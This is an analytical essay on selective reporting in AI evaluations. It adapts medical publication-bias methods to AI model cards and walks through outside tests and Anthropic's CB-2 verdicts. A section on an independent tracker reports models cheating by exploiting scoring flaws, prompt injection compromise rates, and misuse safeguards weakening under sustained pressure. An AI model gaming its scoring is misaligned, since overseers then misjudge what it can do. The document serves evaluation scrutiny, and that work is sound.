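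Palmer, Peters and colleagues (2009), in *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis*, describe a version that shades the areas of statistical significance, so that readers can see whether the gap lies where results would not have been significant. Statisticians can also correct the estimate by fitting a line,

effect = a + b × standard error,

and reading off a, the effect expected from an infinitely large study with no standard error. The method assumes that small and large studies would find the same effect if nobody selected among them. They may not, for example because small trials enrol sicker patients who benefit more. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that a lopsided funnel plot should not be equated with publication bias.

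Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced the p-curve in 2014. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a group of studies. If there is no real effect, these p-values are spread evenly, so 20% lie below 0.01 and another 20% between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is a real effect and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% lie below 0.01 and only about 3% between 0.04 and 0.05.

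The p-curve uses only significant results, so missing non-significant results don't affect it. But it assumes that researchers are equally likely to publish any significant result, however strong. It can also mislead if researchers tried several analyses and published the first one that reached significance.

Selection models, which Larry Hedges and other statisticians developed in the 1980s and 1990s, estimate how a study's result affects its chance of being published. They use a curve f(z) for how often each result z would occur without selection and a function p(z) for the probability that researchers publish it. The frequency of each result in the published record is proportional to f(z) × p(z). In a simple version, p(z) has one value for significant results and another for the rest, and a computer finds the values that best fit the published studies. If the assumed shape of either function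 is wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, use repeated experiments to estimate p(z), the probability that a result with z-statistic z is published. Suppose researchers repeat many published experiments at the same size and publish every new result. Without selection, a significant original followed by a non-significant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If there are 40 cases of the first kind and 4 of the second, non-significant originals were published about a tenth as often as significant ones. This gives only the ratio between the two publication rates, but the ratio is enough to correct an average. Andrews and Kasy can also estimate it without repeats by comparing small and large studies, if they assume that a study's size is unrelated to the size of the true effect. They apply their corrections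 to research on psychology, the minimum wage and treatments for parasitic worms.

### How the corrections performed

The antidepressant trials offer a rare check on these methods because the FDA's records show the right answer. In *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009) pooled the journal results for all the drugs and found a severely lopsided funnel plot. The regression line brought the estimated effect close to the FDA's figure. They concluded that both methods, the funnel plot and the regression, had "worked convincingly".

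The results were worse for individual drugs. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, applied a regression and a selection model to the same journal articles and compared the results with the FDA's data. The table gives, in standard deviations, the estimated advantage over a placebo for four of the drugs and the simple average for all 12.

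| Drug | FDA data | Journals | Journals, selection model | Journals, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sertraline | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average of 12 drugs | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

On average, the selection model removed nearly three quarters of the exaggeration, while the regression overcorrected, giving an estimate half the size of the true effect. For fluoxetine (Prozac), the regression made the estimate worse. All the drug's trials had been published and the estimate from journal articles was almost right, but the regression reduced it to nearly zero.

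The individual funnel plots didn't reveal the 23 missing trials either. The 51 published trials covered 12 drugs, so each plot had only about four points, and none looked lopsided. The selection model also needed outside starting guesses of about an 80% chance of publication for the most precise trials and about 40% for the least precise. Trinquart and colleagues recommend using such models to see how fragile a result is, rather than to produce a final figure.

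### Choosing the outcome afterwards

All these methods deal with missing studies. A trial can also mislead if researchers measure several outcomes and decide afterwards which one to emphasise.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered in advance, which required the researchers to declare their main outcome before they saw the results.

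Unpublished trials probably don't explain the fall, because nearly all of the institute's large trials are published, whatever their results. But 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, much as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Their sample is small, and ordinary care for heart patients also improved during those years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Still, the 12 trials show how much the choice of outcome can affect whether a treatment appears to work.

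AI developers have at least as much freedom, since they can choose among scoring rules, numbers of attempts and ways of treating runs in which the model cheated. METR, for example, produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from one set of runs. A developer could publish every test it ran and still choose the most convenient scoring rule for each, and no correction for missing tests would detect this.

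### Why single model reports are a poor fit

Statisticians usually want at least ten studies for a funnel plot, but few published tests exist for any one dangerous capability. Anthropic, for example, ran three kinds of automated test to judge whether Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 threshold.

The tests also measure different things. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about security and succeeds in 10% of 20 attempts at a long hacking task. Multiple-choice questions take little work to write and run, so the easier test is also the larger one. A funnel plot would be lopsided even if the developer had published everything, and a regression line would wrongly adjust the estimate of the model's ability to above 80%.

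Readers often can't calculate a test's standard error, because they need both the number of successes and the number of attempts, and Kaur found that developers rarely publish both for harm rates. Even with both numbers, the usual formula fails when a model never succeeds. It gives a standard error of zero for 0 successes in 20 attempts, so that test would appear more precise on a funnel plot than one with 500 successes in 1,000 attempts.

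The p-curve and many selection models rely on medicine's conventional cut-off of p = 0.05. AI developers have no common cut-off. Anthropic sets a separate one for each test, such as 0.80 on its pathogen tasks, and other companies use other tests and cut-offs. As a result, too few results fall near any one cut-off to reveal a gap where unpublished results would be.

The direction of selection also differs. Moreno and colleagues, quoted by Palmer and colleagues, warn that their methods may not suit safety results, because a company may want to hide a significant harm. Drug side effects are the closest medical parallel to dangerous capabilities, and there is some evidence that researchers report them more selectively than benefits. Training material from Cochrane (2021) cites two studies of trials whose reports lacked a result that reviewers needed. The reviewers suspected selective reporting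 in 50% of cases where the missing result concerned a benefit and 63% where it concerned a harm.

Trinquart and colleagues assumed that selection worked in a similar way for all the trials. This was plausible for 12 drugs that companies were all trying to sell, but one AI company may want to hide the kind of results another wants to publish. Suppose two companies each get 20 high scores and 20 low scores on hacking tests. One hides half of its high scores to look safe, and the other hides half of its low scores to look capable. Together they publish 30 high scores and 30 low ones, the true proportion, so a correction based on the pooled results would detect no bias. But high scores make up a third of the first company's published scores and two thirds of the second's.

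Publication rates from medicine may not apply to AI tests, because they reflect the habits of drug companies and journal editors, and nobody knows whether AI developers behave similarly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials. Journals published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the others, so welcome results were about twice as likely to appear. The developer in the first example was four times as likely to publish its welcome results. Applying the medical ratio to its tests would raise the estimated share of positive tests only from 10% to 18%, when the true share is 30%.

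Any rate that researchers measured for AI developers would soon be out of date. Turner and colleagues published their first comparison more than 20 years after the FDA approved the earliest of the drugs, and those drugs were still in use. AI developers may replace both their models and the tests within months.

### One benchmark, many models

Some of these problems disappear if readers compare many models on one test, because the scores then measure the same thing. One cut-off, such as the average human score, can also apply to all the scores. The number of released models is public, so readers can at least count how many have no score.

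Suppose developers have published scores for 60 models on a virology test where human experts average 22%. Twelve scores are within five points below that average, and three are within five points above it. If publication didn't depend on the score, the two bands should contain roughly equal numbers, and there would be only about a 2% chance of three or fewer of the 15 scores falling in the upper band. The simplest explanation is that developers are four times as likely to publish a score just below the expert average as one just above it.

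If 15 of the 60 published scores are above the expert average, counting each of those 15 four times raises the estimated share of models that beat the experts from 25% to 57% (60 out of 105).

This correction assumes that developers hide scores far above the average as readily as scores slightly above it. It also assumes that all developers used the same question format, which was not always the case on the real Virology Capabilities Test. Scores could also cluster below the average for another reason, such as developers no longer trying to elicit better performance once a model gets close to it. The published scores would then be misleading too, but counting some of them four times would not fix the problem.

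The method also needs many models with scores near the mark. If only five scores lie close to it, there is a 19% chance that at most one of them would be above it by luck alone. On the real virology test, the latest models score far above the expert average (Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58), so few new scores will fall near it. Independent tests of the same models would give better estimates of the publication rates, because they would show directly which scores the developers left out.

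### Attempts in AI research

Apparently nobody has yet applied these corrections to dangerous capability tests, but a few researchers have looked for selective reporting elsewhere in AI.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviewed more than 2,000 reports on ways to save computing power in AI systems. It could not use funnel plots because it recorded only whether each report claimed an improvement, not how large the improvement was. It checked whether journal and conference papers claimed improvements more often than preprints, which researchers post online without peer review. This can reveal whether editors favor successes, but not whether researchers leave their failures unreported.

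*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined whether scientists leave out inconvenient costs when they report on AI methods. It compared how often papers gave figures for computing costs when the AI method performed better and when it did not, and found no sign of a difference across 1,122 cases (p = 0.814). This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers would be most tempted to leave out a cost when it was high, and the test looked at performance instead.

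A similar test could still be useful for model reports. It needs one item that some reports omit and another that all of them include. For example, a reader could check whether developers describe their elicitation less fully when they report low scores than high ones. If they do, readers should give the low scores less weight.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) is about AI systems that run experiments and write the research papers. Such a system may try several methods and report only the one with the best test results. To detect this automatically, the researchers had to examine the complete history of the experiments, not just the finished paper. The equivalent for a model report would be the developer's test logs.

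## What can tests run by others reveal about the missing results?

Outside groups sometimes test the same model as the developer. If they run a test that the developer left out, their score suggests what the missing result would have been. Comparing their score with the developer's on a published test shows how far the two parties' methods differ. Readers who have both kinds of score can estimate how selective the developer was.

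### Measuring selection from outside

Suppose a developer publishes six hacking tests on which its model averages 20%. An outside group runs the same six, plus four others that the developer also ran but did not publish. The group's averages are 25% on the six and 55% on the four. The group's scores on the shared tests are 5 points higher than the developer's, so the developer probably got about 50% on the four missing tests. The developer's mean over all ten would then be (6 × 20 + 4 × 50) / 10, or 32%. Without the outside scores, a reader would know only that the mean was between 12% and 52%.

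The developer may have left those four out for reasons unrelated to their results. If they are also the four tests on which the outsiders got their highest scores, that looks suspicious. There are 210 ways to choose four tests out of ten, so a random choice would match the top four exactly only once in 210 times. It would include at least three of the top four about 12% of the time, so that much overlap is weak evidence that the developer chose by results. Even an exact match doesn't prove bad intent, since developers sometimes drop a test because models now score near the maximum.

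An institute could run one virology test on 100 models and then check which of them have a score published by their developer. This comparison would give the publication rates needed for statistical corrections.

| | Developer published a score | No published score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats human experts | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Does not | 56 | 14 | 70 |

Developers published scores for 40% of the models that beat the experts and 80% of the others. Among models without a published score, 18 of 32 (56%) beat the experts. We can't tell from the table how many of those 18 scores developers hid, because some developers may never have run the test.

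These rates may not apply to other tests. A company knows that anyone can check its scores on public benchmarks, so it may report them more completely than the results of its private weapons tests.

### Few tests have a second reporter

*Evaluation Cards*, which gathers scattered results into one database, shows how seldom a developer's results can be compared with an outsider's. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, and only 180, about 0.4%, had results from both the developer and an outsider.

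Organisations that measured the same thing often disagreed. In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of those groups (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The paper also gives a figure of 7.2% for all the combinations that had more than one reporter. This is probably lower because most of those reporters used different measures, so their scores could not be compared.

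The 5% threshold doesn't account for luck. Suppose two testers give the same model the same 100 questions in the same setting, and it has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 44% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time if they use 1,000 questions. Luck could therefore explain much of the disagreement if the benchmarks were short, but very little if they were long.

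Different test settings are the other obvious explanation, but readers can rarely check them. The project looks for a few basic facts needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. On the 180 combinations that both sides had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these facts on average and developers 0.0%. Some of this difference may come from how the project collects results. Much of its data comes from testing software that can record settings automatically, and a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a report might not reach the database.

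The database is also incomplete. Thirty organisations contributed results, and English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models are overrepresented. A wider search might find second reports for some of the 98.2% that lack one.

Results reported only by the developer are most common for agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. They make up 15.1% of the combinations there, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Long hacking tasks are agentic, so outside checks are scarcer for a kind of test that is very important for judging danger.

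### o3 on FrontierMath

A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is easy to mistake for concealment. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved fewer than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, reported that the o3 model available to customers had scored about 10%.

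Luck can't explain the difference, because a score of 25% on a 200-problem test has a standard deviation of only about 3 points. But Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the number of problems in FrontierMath had since changed.

Results from another test support the first of these explanations. The ARC Prize Foundation tested both the December version of o3 and the released version on its own puzzles. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more. The released version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Because the same outside group ran all four tests, OpenAI could not have produced this drop by choosing among its own scores. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that users would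 get less computing power per question. It also said it had trained the earlier version on 75% of the puzzle dataset, which may explain part of the drop.

OpenAI had an unusual advantage on FrontierMath, too. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, but not to publish test results. Epoch AI does not suggest that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but outsiders could not rule this out from the score alone. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to allow a check. A model that did far better on the other problems than on those 50 would probably have seen some answers.

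A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI had used some combination of extra computing power, tools, special software and voting among several answers, and was fairly sure that the public could not get such scores from the model.

OpenAI's figures were most likely real scores in a setting that customers couldn't buy. A developer that wants to look capable has a reason to publish such figures, but the higher score is again more useful for judging danger. There is more reason to suspect hidden danger when the outsider's score is higher than the developer's, or when it shows progress that the developer's score did not, as with o3 on the virology test.

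Tests can also contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

### Seeing which result the developer picked

An outsider who publishes scores for every setting can reveal a choice that the developer's own report would hide. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared versions of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. A draft sent to journalists gave the model 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, while the published version gave about 99.9%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's Provider Adapter score at the highest reasoning effort, and the published figure matches the best score across all six effort levels.

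OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal, and pointed out that ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9%. Both statements can be true, and a difference of 1.3 points hardly matters. But ARC Prize's result confirms the score only in that setting. ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its Standard harness.

Fortune also found that OpenAI changed its competitors' scores. On one test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the early afternoon of 3 September, fell to 78% within three hours, and was 83% the next day. A single saved copy of the page would show only one of these scores.

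### Tests that the developer does not choose

Gray Swan, an American AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026. It compares models from different developers on 17 benchmarks, and a developer can't remove a benchmark on which its model does badly.

One benchmark measures how often models cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If a model cheats in half of such scenarios, readers have reason to ask whether its developer counted cheating as success when publishing a high score on a programming test.

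Google's models did much better against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These are different Google models from the one that cheated so often, but a company that chooses which results to publish could advertise the second benchmark and omit the first.

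Most of the tracker measures behaviour and safeguards, not dangerous capabilities. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This shows that determined users can get around refusals, but not how much useful knowledge they would then get.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the conclusions. But it also sells its services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Simple favouritism toward clients is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's model came first on cheating, because the two models with the highest rates also came from Gray Swan's customers.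 A subtler problem is that the company offers developers private tests before release that compare several snapshots and safeguard settings, according to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. It may therefore know of results it can't publish.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform is more directly relevant to dangerous capabilities. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how the platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute could find no dangerous capability tests published by DeepSeek. When a developer publishes no results, even a modest outside test is far more informative than the absence of results.

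### Outside results are selected too

Results from outside testers who need a developer's permission or help are not a random sample. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for a single company, among them METR, SecureBio and the American and British government institutes. It reports that evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed the text and possibly blacked out passages. In other cases, the company wrote its own summary of the findings. The institute's broader AI Safety Index describes external reviews as "far from independent".

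Developers also decide how much time and access testers get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now have days instead of weeks before a release. Testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations. Weak testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is, so these limits produce reassuring results even if nobody censors anything.

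Governments can withhold test results for political reasons. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an exercise in which a few dozen researchers attacked AI systems, including Meta's Llama. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but that NIST never published its report. Wired's anonymous sources said that officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the decision probably didn't depend on how any particular model had performed. The public lost useful evidence, but the evidence that was published was not necessarily biased toward safe results.

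The UK's AI Security Institute began testing advanced models in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of the trends, covers two years of that work. For most of that time, readers could not conclude from the lack of public trend figures that the institute had found nothing alarming.

Academic researchers don't usually need a developer's approval, but they tend to test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. It compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between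 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is much less certain than the fact that many papers lag, because few papers say when the testing took place and Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median lag was only 3.52 points. But authors careful enough to state a date may also choose newer models, so the true median for all papers could lie between this figure and the one that includes estimated dates, or outside that range.

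The papers' settings were also often unclear. Of the full articles about reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% stated whether that feature was on. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any tests, so they can't tell which conclusions would change with a better model. If an academic paper finds that AI is bad at planning laboratory work, readers should check which model it tested, and how, before concluding that a developer's higher score is exaggerated.

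Even an outsider with good access can end up with a biased sample. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of them right. That is about 30 correct answers, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The missing puzzles also tended to be ones the model solved less often at lower settings. ARC Prize therefore kept the result off its leaderboard but disclosed it with a warning.

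### When two sources agree

In the earlier example of 100 models, a single honest negative result from the developer lowered the probability of danger from 20% to 5%. If an outsider then tests the model and also gets a negative result, the further effect on that probability depends on whether the outsider could have found what the developer missed.

| The outsider's test | Probability of danger after two negatives |
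|---|---|
| Is as good as the developer's, and its errors are unrelated | 1% |
| Finds half of the dangerous models that the developer missed | 3% |
| Misses every dangerous model that the developer missed | 5% |

The last row covers outsiders who use the developer's prompts and tools, and those who review the developer's scores without running new tests. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic supplied, so where it agreed with Anthropic, much of that agreement rests on the same evidence. Such a review can find mistakes in the developer's reasoning, but a reader who counted it as a second set of tests would be too confident.

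When there is only one outside tester, a company's right to block publication doesn't weaken a published negative result, because the test was just as likely to come out negative whether or not the company would have suppressed a positive one. The right does change what readers can infer when nothing is published. It becomes a serious problem when there are several testers. If nine work independently and the company publishes only one finding, a negative is no stronger evidence than one that a developer picked from nine attempts of its own, and the probability of danger stays at about 18%. A long list of outside testers is therefore reassuring only if readers can see what each of them found.

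Two sources with the same motive can agree on a wrong figure. Suppose a model averages 50 points on the 100-question test from earlier, with scores that vary by luck. If its developer and a friendly auditor each run the test ten times and publish their lowest score, both will report about 42 and appear to confirm each other. If the developer publishes its lowest score and a critic publishes the highest of ten, they will report about 42 and 58, and the true average will lie between them. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the second source would have gained by disagreeing. For example, hackers who earn prizes for breaking a model's safeguards have every reason to report a success. If they fail after a serious effort, that is much better evidence that the safeguards work than another reassuring score from the developer would be.

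## How would a careful reader work through a real model report?

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (help with known chemical and biological weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (replacing the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones). In the card's summary, Anthropic supports this judgment by reporting that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests. A reader who wants to check the judgment therefore has to start with the Mythos 5.1 card, which came out three weeks earlier and explains the reasoning in detail.

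### What is the claim?

In that earlier card, Anthropic makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1. Anthropic already applies safeguards for that threshold, such as filters that check requests in real time and rewards for people who report ways around them. A hidden alarming result on a CB-1 test would therefore change little, so a reader learns more from checking the safeguards than from looking for gaps in the tests.

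Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, so it needs evidence that the model lacks a capability. The threshold covers the whole path from designing a new agent to testing, formulating and spreading it. Anthropic admits some uncertainty. It also gives Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, and these would limit the damage if the verdict were wrong.

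### Which tests should be there?

A careful reader would list the evidence they expect before looking at any scores, because otherwise the published tests can look like the only possible ones. They can draw some items from the wording of the threshold and others from the developer's earlier cards. For Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic reported in May 2025 on uplift trials, private questions on biological weapons, a test of creative biology, and LAB-Bench (a set of questions about laboratory research). The weapons section for Mythos 5.1 has no figures for any of these.

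| Evidence a reader might expect on CB-2 | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings, biology | Published | Median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Expert ratings, chemistry | Published | 3, 3 and 0 |
| RNA design test | Published | Eight runs per model, compared with 57 people |
| Virus shell prediction | Published | Eight runs in each of five conditions |
| Planning exercise with biologists | Described, with few figures | Five teams |
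| Weapon designs by Anthropic's science fellows | Mentioned without figures | Plans rated "marginally feasible" |
| Uplift trials | Mentioned without figures | Named under the methods and again in the conclusions |
| Fixing the model's weaknesses with better prompts and software | Mentioned without figures | Helped somewhat |
| Automated test on chemical weapons | Absent | Only the expert ratings cover chemistry |
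| Outside judgment on the threshold | Absent | Partners ran or graded single tests |

Some of the missing evidence may be elsewhere in the card. The chapter on general capabilities has sections on organic chemistry and laboratory protocols, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life science benchmarks. These tests measure useful skills, many of which a weapons team would also need.

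### How did Anthropic run the tests?

In the RNA test, the model receives RNA sequences with measurements of an unknown property. It must predict the measurements for other sequences and design new sequences that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that supplied the test, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field.

Anthropic set two thresholds for notable capability. A model passes the lower one if its average score beats 75% of the 57 people tested, and the higher one if its average beats the best person. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both parts of the test, and its prediction score was also above the 90th percentile. The higher threshold is very demanding, since a model could outscore 56 of the 57 people and still miss it.

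One of the eight runs beat the best person at prediction, which shows that Mythos 5.1 can do this. The test gives little information about how often it would, because one success in eight has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 47%.

The people had at most two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In another condition, models had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in that condition. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra time and how much from the old reports, but the model could clearly do better than it did in the first setting.

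Anthropic's chart of the RNA results omits the dots for runs that scored below the median person. The caption explains this rule and gives the number of attempts per model, which is eight, so a reader can count the dots and work out how many runs are missing. The omission would be serious if readers did not know the number of attempts.

The model version is harder to establish. In one passage, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In another, it says the red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only version, and that several CB-1 scores also come from that version. The second passage is more specific and probably the accurate one.

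This difference matters because the verdict on CB-2 depends mostly on red teaming. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it found are somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released model. It says it can readily see similar weaknesses in the released model, but publishes no expert ratings for that model. The published ratings may therefore make Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is.

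### Do the published results support the verdict?

Anthropic gives four reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model rarely produces original ideas, and it shows poor strategic judgment, for example by accepting a weak plan until someone challenges it. It sometimes misrepresents earlier research findings. It also presents guesses, such as yields and doses, as if they were reliable estimates. No expert gave the model a 4, the rating for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

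However, Mythos 5.1 passed the mark for notable capability on both automated CB-2 tests. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" signs of the ability to design new biological sequences. This is reasonable, but it means a low score would have reassured Anthropic, while a high score does not change its conclusion.

The planning exercise also gives some reason to doubt the verdict. Five biologists, each working with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without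 the model.

Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise. That sounds close to what CB-2 describes, but the specialists were not the world's leading experts, and the task was to defend a crop, not to build a weapon. Five teams are also too few to show much. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams out of five.

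The science fellows' results support Anthropic's verdict better. The fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, and their plans had significant gaps in laboratory procedures and logistics. They also reported that they had to draw on their own knowledge to get useful answers.

Anthropic published all this evidence, so a reader can dispute the verdict without accusing the company of hiding results. The disagreement would be about how much to rely on a few experts' judgments when the three chemists' ratings ranged from 0 to 3.

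### What could the gaps hide?

The missing uplift figures have several possible explanations. Anthropic writes that it may skip expensive investigations such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It doesn't state that it skipped them for Mythos 5.1, and it cites uplift trials in its conclusions, though it may mean trials of earlier models.

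Anthropic states that no expert it tested with has yet given any model the top rating. If one had, leaving that rating out of the chart would not be enough to hide it, because the statement would be false. Anthropic could still have influenced the ratings through its choice of experts, tasks and model version.

A reader can be less suspicious of an omission when the developer announces it. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test from future cards because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. That test gave the most reassuring CB-1 result, so dropping it will not make later models look safer.

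A reader can turn these considerations into a rough range for the probability that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2. The starting probability should take into account its predecessor, Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic wrote that its verdict on Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Suppose a trusting reader starts at 10% and a sceptical one at 30%.

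The readers then estimate how often a model that crosses CB-2 would fail to get a single 4 from the experts. The trusting reader says 10%, while the sceptical reader says 60% because the experts may not know how to draw out the model's best answers. Both assume that a model below CB-2 would never get a 4.

Finally, they consider the lack of a published uplift trial. The trusting reader thinks Anthropic didn't run one. The sceptical reader thinks Anthropic would hide an alarming result, and that there was a 25% chance it would publish a trial if the model was below CB-2.

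| | Trusting reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that the model crosses CB-2 | 10% | 30% |
| After no expert gave a 4 | 1% | 20% |
| After silence about the uplift trial | 1% | 26% |

The resulting probability ranges from about 1% to 26%. The inputs are guesses, but changing them one at a time shows which matters most. If the trusting reader adopts only the sceptic's view of the missing trial, the probability rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. Adopting only the sceptic's starting point raises it to 4%, and adopting only the sceptic's view of the ratings raises it to 6%. The range therefore depends most on how often these experts would give a 4 to a model that deserved it, which nobody has measured.

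The same calculation shows how strong selection would have to be to overturn the verdict. The sceptical reader would think the model more likely than not crosses CB-2 only if there were at least a 74% chance that Anthropic would have run and published an uplift trial on a model below the threshold. For the trusting reader, that chance would have to be at least 99%. Anthropic warns that it sometimes skips such trials, so even 74% seems too high.

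### Does the verdict carry over to Opus 5.5?

Anthropic's comparison with Mythos 5.1 is useful, but it makes the verdict on Opus 5.5 depend on the verdict on Mythos 5.1, which relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. Each step was modest, but several modest steps can together cross a threshold that the first model was already close to. If the latest step raises the sceptical reader's odds by a quarter, the upper end of the range rises from 26% to 30%.

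Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several" of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which leaves open whether it improved on the others. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to its safety policy, so readers comparing verdicts from different months should check which definition applied.

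Outside testing adds less than it may seem to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR did not test weapons capabilities, so its findings provide no evidence about CB-2. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

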